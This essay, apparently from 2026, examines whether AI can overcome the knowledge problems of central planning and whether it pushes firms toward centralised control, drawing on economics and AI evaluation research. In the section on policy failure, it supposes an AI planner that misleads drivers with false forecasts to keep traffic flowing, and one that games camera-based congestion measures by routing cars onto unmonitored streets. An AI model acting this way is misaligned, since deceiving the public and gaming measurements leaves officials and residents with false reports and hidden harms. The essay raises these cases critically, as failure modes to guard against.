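In a 2026 essay, the Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She may be responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech or a change since their last meeting, but she experiences these cues as one impression and could not list them. An AI system might learn from recordings of many such meetings and the outcomes of the loans. The institute replies that somebody has to choose what to record, and may leave out the handshake. That choice already depends on the kind of judgement the system is supposed to learn.

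She also takes part in the meeting, so she can ask another question and see how he reacts, and her reputation is at stake. The institute grants that an AI system could learn to talk to clients and could receive rewards that imitate having something to lose. It still doubts that the system would notice when its whole way of judging clients no longer fitted the case, because the reward would already have defined success.

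The example combines several claims that need separate answers. She can't explain her judgement, but that is no obstacle in itself, because machine learning works from examples and doesn't need an explanation. Polanyi thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, but the institute accepts that self-driving cars now perform very well. The missing handshake is a data-collection problem that a camera might solve. The worry about fixed categories is more serious, but bank managers also miss things they have not learned to look for.

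The institute thinks that reading people is a different kind of task from driving, and that more processing power does not narrow the gap. It gives no evidence that managers' impressions predict which borrowers will repay. A bank could test this by having managers and an AI system judge the same applicants, then counting the defaults. Until someone does, the example only illustrates one way an AI planner might fall short.

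Other writers expect AI to absorb much of this knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) presents an economic model in which AI turns tacit local knowledge into knowledge that can be written down and transferred. Upadhyaya's *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier* argues that AI agents can acquire situated knowledge such as a factory foreman's.

The AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek in July 2026, in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, and that a single central AI would fail for the same reason. Chess and mathematics are different, in its view, because the goal can be stated in advance and nothing relevant is hidden. A shopkeeper who rearranges her shelves has several goals and knows things about her customers that aren't in any database.

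The abilities of AI systems in 2026 fit this distinction fairly well. Thinking Machines itself notes that the best models were solving long-standing mathematical problems on their own. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the AI evaluation group METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means the system, working alone, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long, mostly in software. But such tests give the system its goal, so a high score is weak evidence of whether it could find out what the shopkeeper knows.

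Thinking Machines objects to collecting everyone's knowledge in one place, where it would soon be out of date. It does not claim that AI can never learn this knowledge, and its own business is building models that organisations can train on their own work. It released its first model, Inkling, the same month, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. The company therefore gains if customers believe that one central model won't be enough, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

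That makes the speed of learning important. If thousands of copies of an AI system worked in shops and banks and reported back every hour, the central system might stay nearly up to date. A model trained once and then left unchanged would need another way to take in new facts. Tacit knowledge therefore looks like a partial obstacle. AI systems can learn some skills that people can't explain, but they need to be close to the work and to keep learning from it.

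### Knowledge that comes from trying

Some of the facts a planner needs may not exist yet. Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* compares market competition to a sports contest, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance. Firms have to try different products and methods before anyone can learn which products people want and which methods make them cheaply.

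The economist Israel Kirzner distinguished having information from noticing what to do with it. In a story that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother buys a toy for five dollars to calm her teething baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container. She had the parts at home and could have made it for less than a dollar, but it never occurred to her. The story is a weak argument against a superhuman planner because the mother knew everything she needed and only failed to put it together. A computer can keep searching through combinations of known facts at little expense.

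The Sony Walkman is a harder case. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute argues that even far more survey data would not have led Sony to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed.

Lange had made almost the same observation, that the television industry creates the demand for television sets, but drew the opposite conclusion. If new products change what people want, today's prices cannot show which investments will pay off, so he thought planners should make the large, long-term ones. Neither planners nor investors know what people will want in the future, but a market lets many investors bet on different guesses.

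The Walkman story supports that narrower point better than it supports the claim that data were useless. Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and listen to music in their cars, and an AI system could have seen that too. He also overruled his colleagues, so the decision was centralized within Sony. The important facts are that Sony didn't need permission from its rivals or a ministry, and that it risked its own money. The Walkman is also a success picked out afterwards, so we can't learn from it how many confident executives ignored their surveys and were wrong.

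A planner could run trials of its own, such as selling a new product in three towns before making millions. A more intelligent planner would predict better and waste fewer trials, which would speed up discovery. Trying the product on simulated people would be cheaper still, but current systems do this badly. In the survey tests by Jia and colleagues, even 2026 models did worst on people who gave unusual answers, and the first customers for a strange new product are likely to be unusual.

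Letting many AI agents try different ideas would add variety. Each agent would need a budget and the freedom to pursue ideas that the others thought foolish, and agents that failed would have to lose their budgets. This begins to look like a market with AI entrepreneurs. If one authority chose all the trials, it would tend to miss ideas it had no reason to take seriously. Everyone would also bear the losses from its mistakes, whereas an entrepreneur who is wrong mostly loses their own money and that of willing investors.

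The loss would be difficult to measure. Hayek admitted that nobody can check how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, since checking would require already knowing the facts. He relied instead on the broad record of societies with and without competition. He also conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if one computer held all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire, but he claimed that no known method could put it there.

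### Planning better than today

The Cosmos Institute puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to replace markets, because a society that dismantles its price system cannot easily reverse the decision. This demand is fair for a plan that covers the whole economy, but it applies less strongly to an AI planner that improves existing public policy.

One reader of the essay replied that perfect central planning may be impossible, but there is plenty of room to make current planning ten times better. Governments already decide where to build roads and how many nurses to train. Large firms plan too, and Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a visitor from Mars would see mostly organisations on Earth, with markets as the lines between them. Shalizi expects planning to work in more areas as computers improve, provided planners can get good data. He adds that firms can plan partly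 because profit gives them a clear and narrow goal, which a government doesn't have.

Others would keep markets but use AI to change what suppliers are paid for. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver, instead of for hours or subscriptions. The Cosmos Institute objects that payment would then depend on an AI system's definition of benefit, which few people would inspect. Dissatisfied customers could switch to a competing intermediary, but they would still have to recognise that theirs was measuring benefit badly.

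For the road charge, the knowledge problem is fairly small. The planner needs to know how full the roads are and roughly what an hour's delay costs people, and it can leave the plumber and the office worker to decide whether to drive. It can use Lange's trial and error on real drivers, raising the charge when the roads are jammed and lowering it when they are empty. If the same planner also had to decide which firms should get vans and where the plumbers should work, it would need far more of what only the firms and plumbers know.

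Partial success has its own risks. The reader who wanted planning to be ten times better also warned that a state with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could do significant damage in the process. Such a state might know enough to plan in great detail but still miss facts that matter to the people it plans for.

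## How could an AI-designed policy fail without anyone noticing?

Even a planner with good data can choose a bad policy. People normally catch such mistakes by comparing forecasts with results, watching the statistics, asking another expert or listening to complaints. All of these checks can fail, and handing policy to AI systems makes several of them less reliable.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

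In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. The models relied on patterns in past data, for example that unemployment tended to be lower in years with higher inflation. But if a government allowed more inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear. The general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so data from an old policy may not describe how they will behave under a new one.

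A published forecast can also change behaviour, an effect computer scientists call performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

Suppose 10,000 cars usually enter the city centre at eight in the morning, and the planner publishes that figure as its forecast for tomorrow. Some drivers change their plans to avoid the jam. Let their response be

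cars = 12,000 − 0.6 × forecast

Only 6,000 cars come, so the forecast has made itself wrong. The planner then forecasts 6,000 for the next day, drivers expect clear roads, and 8,400 come. The errors shrink each day until the forecast settles at 7,500 and 7,500 cars come. If drivers responded more strongly to the forecast, the number of cars might be 18,750 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 10,000 would then bring 3,750 cars, and a forecast of 3,750 would bring 13,125, so the planner's error would grow when it learned from the latest data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys this kind of loop, in which a model changes the data that its developers later use to retrain it.

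A public forecast can come true even when people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the proof that some such forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within limits and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Economists proved this after Oskar Morgenstern, also an economist, argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. Their result shows that he was too pessimistic. In the example, a forecast of 7,500 comes true for both groups of drivers, and a planner that knew how they respond could calculate it at once. The Cosmos Institute is right that an economy shifts when someone observes it and intervenes, but this alone does not make the economy unpredictable.

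A forecast can also come true and still do harm. Suppose the planner predicts that a shopping street will decline, so the city cuts the street's bus service, and the shops close. Anyone checking the forecast against the result will count it as a success. A false forecast can also prevent harm. If traffic flows freely only below 7,000 cars, an accurate forecast of 7,500 means a jam, but a false forecast of 10,000 could prevent it by keeping drivers away. A planner rewarded for smooth traffic would therefore have an incentive to mislead drivers.

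The best reply is to experiment before rolling a policy out. The city could cut buses on randomly chosen streets, keep them on others, and compare how the shops do. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate margins of error when predictions affect outcomes. Trials are less informative about slow responses. Few families would move house because of a six-month road charge, but some might if they expected it to last. In the AI Economist, simulated workers adapted to each new tax, which partly answers Lucas's objection if real workers would adapt in the same way.

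### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services recorded a cluster of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, which suggests that staff had adjusted the times.

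This problem can arise even if the planner doesn't cheat, because searching hard for a high score also finds the plans whose scores are most inflated. Suppose each plan's score is its real benefit plus a measurement error, and the two follow independent bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score is then error. The highest-scoring of ten plans will score about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is real benefit. The highest-scoring of a million will score about 6.9, of which 3.4 is real. The larger search finds a plan with more real benefit, but the score overstates that benefit by about 3.4 points instead of 1.1.

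If some plans can raise the measured score by doing harm, a harder search may find them. For example, suppose a city measures congestion with cameras on its main roads. An AI planner searching millions of possible road-pricing schemes might find one that sends cars through side streets without cameras. Overall delays would rise, but the council would see only the improvement on the main roads.

One remedy is to hide some measurements from the planner. The city could pay people to time journeys through the side streets and compare their results with the official score. But if the planner learns which plans fail this audit, the audit becomes another target. A separate AI system could also search each plan for ways it might raise the score without helping anyone. Human officials exploit targets too, as the ambulance times show, but they can't try a million schemes, and most of them know what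 the target was meant to achieve.

### Simplifying a society

The political scientist James Scott described a slower kind of failure in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield. Mixed forests were hard to count, so the foresters replaced them with rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The second grew noticeably worse. Since a generation took about 80 years, the foresters who had planned the change never saw it fail.

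The timber figures left out the fallen leaves, insects and undergrowth that kept the soil fertile, and the villagers who gathered fodder, firewood and medicinal plants. As the forest became less useful to the villagers, fewer people had a reason to notice it changing. Scott thought states often do the same to societies. They simplify a place to measure it, reshape it to fit the measurements, and so lose the local practices that would have shown them what was wrong.

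A road charge could do the same on a small scale. Suppose a traffic warden has always let a baker's van stop on the pavement at six in the morning, because the bakery has no back entrance. No database records this arrangement. The planner replaces wardens with cameras, the cameras fine the baker every day, and she closes the shop. Recorded parking offences fall, and the warden, the only official who could have explained why, has lost his job.

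An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, calls such simplified pictures coarse-grainings and points out that no large society can work without them. Market prices, opinion polls and AI models are all examples. Training AI models for good average results makes them less accurate in rare situations, and they may give no warning when such a situation arises.

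Defenders of AI planning can reply that the foresters counted only timber because counting anything else cost too much. An AI system could track every tree and plan each hectare separately, so it might simplify less than any human ministry. That is an advantage, but more data about trees would not have revealed a problem in the soil. A more reliable protection is to leave some places out of the plan. The foresters could have compared each plantation with a patch of old woodland kept beside it. The drawback is that if the plan is good, the places left out miss its benefits.

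### Many advisers, the same mistakes

A government that doubts one AI model could consult several, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

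Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts a group of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

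independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *ρ* at 0.56, three judges are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The table also includes weaker models that anyone can download:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
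| 5 weaker models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading and 5 weaker models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed group was the most independent, but the vote of the three strong models was more accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding different judges can therefore help, but not if their accuracy is too far below that of the others.

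Other tests also give little support for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of maths problems, over twice the 2.3% he would have predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from the same small model were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

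The models in these tests answered questions with known answers, but policy questions rarely have them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, came closer to real policy by asking four models to divide up the social budgets of Spain and Germany. All four gave pensions far less than the 40–45% typical in Europe, about 15% on average, and they gave housing about four times its usual share. Part of the gap arises because the models also had to fund education and justice, and the usual shares leave almost no room for those. Existing budgets also aren't necessarily right. Still, a finance minister who consulted all four models could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

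Different models don't always make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although the correlation reached 0.90 in a group of other models. A government would need to test the models on the kind of problem it wants them to solve before treating their answers as independent opinions.

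It could also keep human experts, whose mistakes may differ more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models with a crowd of human forecasters on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the crowd was more accurate than any of the models. Unforeseeable events raise that correlation because they count as errors for every model. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule this out.

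Human institutions also fail together, as when banks relied on similar risk models before the 2008 financial crisis. AI may increase the number of institutions that share one source of advice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that relying on the same algorithm can benefit each user but leave society worse off. If every country adopts the best available tax planner, each may get better advice than before, but none can learn from a neighbour that tried something else.

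### Approval without understanding

A council could ask its own staff to check an AI-designed plan, but the plan may be too complex for anyone to follow. Mistakes could then go unnoticed, which should worry even people who would accept a plan they don't understand.

Fluent writing makes an AI-designed policy's errors harder to notice. When Manrique and colleagues asked models for written answers about Colombian law, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and only about half the laws they cited were correct. The models whose answers seemed most relevant to the question tended to be less accurate. The models had no internet access, so a system that could look up the law would probably do better.

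Reviewers sometimes miss errors that anyone could check. Alex Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, describes a $440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. AI tools had inserted references to works that did not exist, and Deloitte had to refund part of the fee in 2025. A made-up reference is much easier to find than a bad assumption inside an economic model. ACUS (2024), a US federal agency that studies administrative procedure, warns that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful".

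If nobody can check the planner's reasoning, the council has to rely on its record. Suppose the planner has made 200 decisions without a serious error. By a common statistical rule, the council can be about 95% confident that the planner's rate of serious errors is below 3/200, or 1.5%, but only if future decisions resemble past ones. The record is least informative in unfamiliar situations, such as a pandemic or the arrival of a new kind of vehicle, when the council would also find it hardest to judge the plan for itself.

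AI could also help check policies. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using language models to question human interpretations and expose possible biases, and they could question another AI system's plan in the same way. Finding a flaw is often easier than designing a good policy, since one clear counterexample is enough. But Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. An AI checker is more useful when it produces something a person can verify, such as a street where the forecast is clearly wrong.

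The other reply is that human decisions are often bad too. Jennifer Pahlka, a specialist in government technology, testified that one in six decisions about who qualifies for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, is substantively wrong, or 44% if procedural errors are included. This is a strong argument for trying AI on such decisions, but a weaker one for using it to design policy. Caseworkers make many separate mistakes, some of which applicants can appeal, while a mistake in the rule itself affects everyone the rule covers, even if staff apply it perfectly.

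### Comments that cost nothing to write

People affected by a bad policy may still complain, and governments rely on those complaints. US federal agencies must invite public comments before they adopt most regulations. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a survey of 52 government offices, almost all of which said comments had led to substantive changes in final rules.

Broughel argues that AI could ruin this source of information. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so a comment suggested that its sender had a stake in the outcome and something useful to say. With AI, anyone can produce one with little effort. He compares this to economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones (lemons), they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which leaves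 an even larger share of lemons. Similarly, if agencies start to discount all comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write them.

The loss can be large even if nobody deliberately ignores any comments. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 100 of which contain something new, and its staff can read 1,000 closely. If 99,000 AI-generated comments also arrive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about one of those 100.

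People were faking public comments on a mass scale before modern chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). According to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million. Copied comments look alike, and AI mainly helps such campaigns by removing that weakness.

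A recent case in California is less clear. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that an air-quality agency received more than 20,000 emails against proposed fees on gas heaters through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. The agency contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake, and CiviClick's chief executive said that AI had not written them. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, according to *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* (Wilkins). Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by the campaign organiser's count, so the emails may not have decided the vote.

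Even the number of comments can mislead. As a test, Marcum and Haddad raised the displayed total for one proposal from 310 to over a million by entering large numbers in a form that asked how many people a comment represented (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026. US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026), but elected politicians may still pay attention to the number.

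The same AI tools that write comments can group near-copies and pick out unusual arguments, which would help agencies handle a large number of sincere comments. They are less useful for deciding whether a plausible story about a failing bakery is true. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposes letting agencies disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently. A ban on all AI-written text would go too far, because it would also exclude people who use AI to express their own views. Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator rose fivefold by September 2026, and Alex Chen attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI to file them, some of whom might never have written without it.

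The Brennan Center also recommends surveying people who are known to have used a service. For the road charge, the council could interview a few hundred randomly chosen drivers, shopkeepers and bus passengers. A lobby group can send a million emails, but it can't choose who gets interviewed. The survey would give a fair picture of common problems, though it could easily miss a rare one, such as a single baker whose van has nowhere to stop.

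## Does AI make central control more efficient than local control?

In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat putting decisions where the knowledge is as the key principle of organisational design. A traffic warden who lets a baker's van stop on the pavement fits this principle, because the warden knows about the bakery and also decides whether to fine the baker. Hayek thought much local knowledge could never reach the centre, but if AI can get it there, it may be better to make the decisions there too.

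Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, who was at OpenAI and Harvard when she presented the slides, turned the argument into a mathematical model of a firm. In the model, central control means that a company's headquarters owns the assets, such as shops and ovens. Central control is more efficient than local control if it produces more total value after subtracting the cost of everyone's efforts, regardless of who gets that value.

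### Two cafés and a headquarters

Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters into recipes and suppliers. No contract can specify this effort, because no court could check how well a manager has learned her customers' tastes. So all three work only as hard as their expected share of the proceeds makes worthwhile, and that share depends on who owns the cafés.

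In the model, the three parties first agree who will own what, then put in their effort, and finally divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. This rule pays each party the average of what it would add to the business across every order in which the parties could join. The three parties can join in six orders. A manager joins last in two of them, and between headquarters and the other manager in one. In the other three, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, because the model does not let the managers work together without headquarters.

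Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then introduce two numbers:

- *α* (between 0 and 1) is how much a manager's extra effort is worth when she works alone with her own café, as a share of what it is worth when she works with headquarters.
- *λ* (at least 1) is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together.

Suppose one extra day spent learning local tastes is worth £12 when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owns the café, she can expect a sixth of that, or £2, plus half of what the day is worth to her alone. With *α* at 0.2, that half comes to £1.20, so she gets £3.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but her sixth is now worth £2 × *λ*. (Her reward for joining last is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison.) Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work if *λ*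 is above 1.6. For any *α*, the condition is

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters also has more reason to work when it owns the cafés, so whenever this condition holds, central ownership is more efficient.

So far the example has assumed that headquarters can run a café without its manager's knowledge. The result changes if, as in Hayek's argument, only the manager knows her customers and she can't pass that knowledge on. Her café is then worthless to headquarters when she is absent, so owning the second café adds nothing unless its manager is there too. The manager gets £2 under central ownership and £3.20 under local ownership, while headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better however large *λ* is. Once AI can record what the managers know and send it to headquarters, the earlier condition applies again.

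This is a narrow case for central control. In the two-café model, central ownership changes what each party could do if the others walked out, and therefore how hard each one works. It does not produce a better plan, because all three parties end up working together whoever owns the cafés. Nor does the model show that an AI planner would make better decisions than the managers. The model also treats the transfer of knowledge as a purely technical matter, although a manager who expects to lose her fallback has good reason to withhold some of what she knows.

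Central control can be more efficient and still leave the local party worse off, as in an example from *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018). A wholesaler and a retailer split their revenue equally because each knows something the other needs. Both hold back some effort, since half of any gain goes to the other. Then sensors and prediction software give the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local customers. The wholesaler can now hire the retailer for the right amount of work and pay only enough to make the job worth taking. With the paper's figures multiplied by 32 to give whole numbers, the total surplus rises from 6 to 8, with the wholesaler's part rising from 3 to 8 and the retailer's falling from 3 to 0.

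### When headquarters can handle only some of the cafés

Even if all the knowledge can travel, headquarters may be unable to use it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* local units, of which headquarters can process only *K*, meaning that it takes in their information and coordinates them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient whenever

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

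With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, this is the same as 1 + 3*α*. The fraction *N*/*K* appears because all the managers lose their fallback when headquarters owns everything, but only *K* units benefit from joint direction. For ten units, *λ* has to exceed these values:

| Units headquarters can process | Managers achieve little alone (*α* = 0.2) | Managers achieve a lot alone (*α* = 0.8) |
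|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

AI lowers the threshold by raising *K*. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote, language models could already take in hundreds of pages at once, and some a couple of thousand. They could also search much larger collections for relevant facts. If managers achieve little alone, joint direction must make their effort over six times as valuable to reach the threshold when headquarters can process two units, but only about 24% more valuable when it can process all ten.

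In the model, central ownership is always more efficient when *λ* is above the threshold, but it can also be more efficient when *λ* is below it. For example, if recipes and suppliers matter far more to a chain than local tastes, central ownership could be better with a *λ* of only 1.1, because it makes headquarters work harder. So a chain whose *λ* is below the threshold can't conclude that it should sell its cafés to their managers.

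Some of the model's simplifications favour central control. One is that *λ* has the same value however many units headquarters combines and whichever they are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest reading it as a minimum, but a café and a steelworks have much less to coordinate than two cafés, which can share a delivery van. Another is that managers can't work together without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig justify a central hub partly on the grounds that ten units dealing directly with each other need 90 links, counting each direction separately, while a hub needs only ten. This reason is much weaker if AI agents make it easy for the units to negotiate with each other.

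### Evidence from American shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to predict that firms will be larger on average, industries will be more concentrated, and local managers will have less autonomy. Most of their evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer numbers. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan".

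Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. In 1987 it began linking its stores by satellite to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, which could then follow the sales of each product in real time. Managers there decided which items each store would stock and how many of each.

Meanwhile, the share of US retail sales and employment held by businesses with a single shop fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other research they cite finds that firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow, much more in sales than in staff.

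In both company cases, computers took decisions away from store managers, but this is weak evidence about AI because Mrs. Fields and Walmart built their systems long before modern machine learning. The national figures don't separate the effects of technology from those of other causes, such as mergers. A chain can also grow because of its power over suppliers and rivals rather than its efficiency.

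Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe Walmart's arrival in Independence, Iowa. The store sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year there, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Over the next four years, a dozen local businesses closed. Shoppers clearly moved to Walmart, but the figures don't show how much of its advantage came from a better-informed head office and how much from its size.

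Research on firms' spending on AI is more relevant. Northwest Education's *Investing in AI Boosts Firm Growth* summarises work by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson, who found that firms investing more in AI increased their sales and employment, and that their industries became more concentrated. This fits the first two predictions, but a growing firm can leave decisions to its local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they leave future research to test whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions.

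### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several reasons why control might not become centralised. Some knowledge may be too hard to record, or may concern cases so rare that there is almost no data on them. They expect this obstacle to shrink as AI systems become able to learn from fewer examples.

AI systems may need to make decisions locally when delays matter. Financial firms place trading programs close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth. Few public policies need such speed. For example, a computer on another continent could update a road charge every 15 minutes.

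Unforeseen events are a more serious problem for central control. Even AI systems can't write contracts that cover every possible event, so a local system may need the right to act when something unexpected happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that a single capable AI agent often does at least as well as a group of agents. But the tests they cite compared how well the systems performed assigned tasks, so they don't show who should be able to act when nobody has defined the task.

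Laws and preferences could also keep decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy law can stop companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge even if an AI system would be just as accurate. These limits need not weaken as AI improves, but they last only as long as governments and the public want them. Overall, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. They concede that the shift may not be steady, since local decisions can work better in turbulent times.

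### Know-how that flows outwards

University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, that AI could instead decentralise power. He agrees that AI may centralise power in organisations but thinks Brynjolfsson and Hitzig may underestimate what it does for everyone else.

His main objection is that in a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge belongs to headquarters, which knows how to run marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If AI can extract tacit knowledge, it can extract this too. A café owner could then forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can move from the centre to local businesses, but maintain that the centre still has the advantage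 where units depend heavily on each other.

Goldfarb also expects AI to make individuals more capable. He cites a 2025 experiment in which people working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Small firms can also get the benefits of coordination without a common owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give small sellers advanced tools for payments, deliveries and data analysis, while the sellers make their own business decisions.

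In the model, both arguments amount to a higher *α*, which raises the threshold for central ownership. If AI lets headquarters process all ten cafés instead of two, but also raises *α* from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold still falls from 6.2 to about 2, so the centre gains more than the managers do. But a chain whose computers already track every store would gain little from a higher *K*, so giving its managers better AI could have the larger effect.

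Whether individuals get these abilities depends on how widely AI spreads. Goldfarb thinks it could spread fast, as personal computers and mobile phones did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. He adds that competition between models, including ones that anyone can download, would make it harder for AI developers to centralise power through their platforms. The OECD finds that the market for general-purpose models has been dynamic over the past three years, but that risks to competition remain elsewhere in the supply chain.

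These figures count people who use a chatbot at all, which is different from having a system as capable as a large company's. Platforms are also only partly decentralised. A seller on Amazon chooses what to offer, but Amazon sets her fees and decides how high her products rank in search results. Goldfarb does not claim that decentralisation is always good. Giving more people powerful AI could, for example, make cyberattacks and misinformation easier.

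### Tests from 2026

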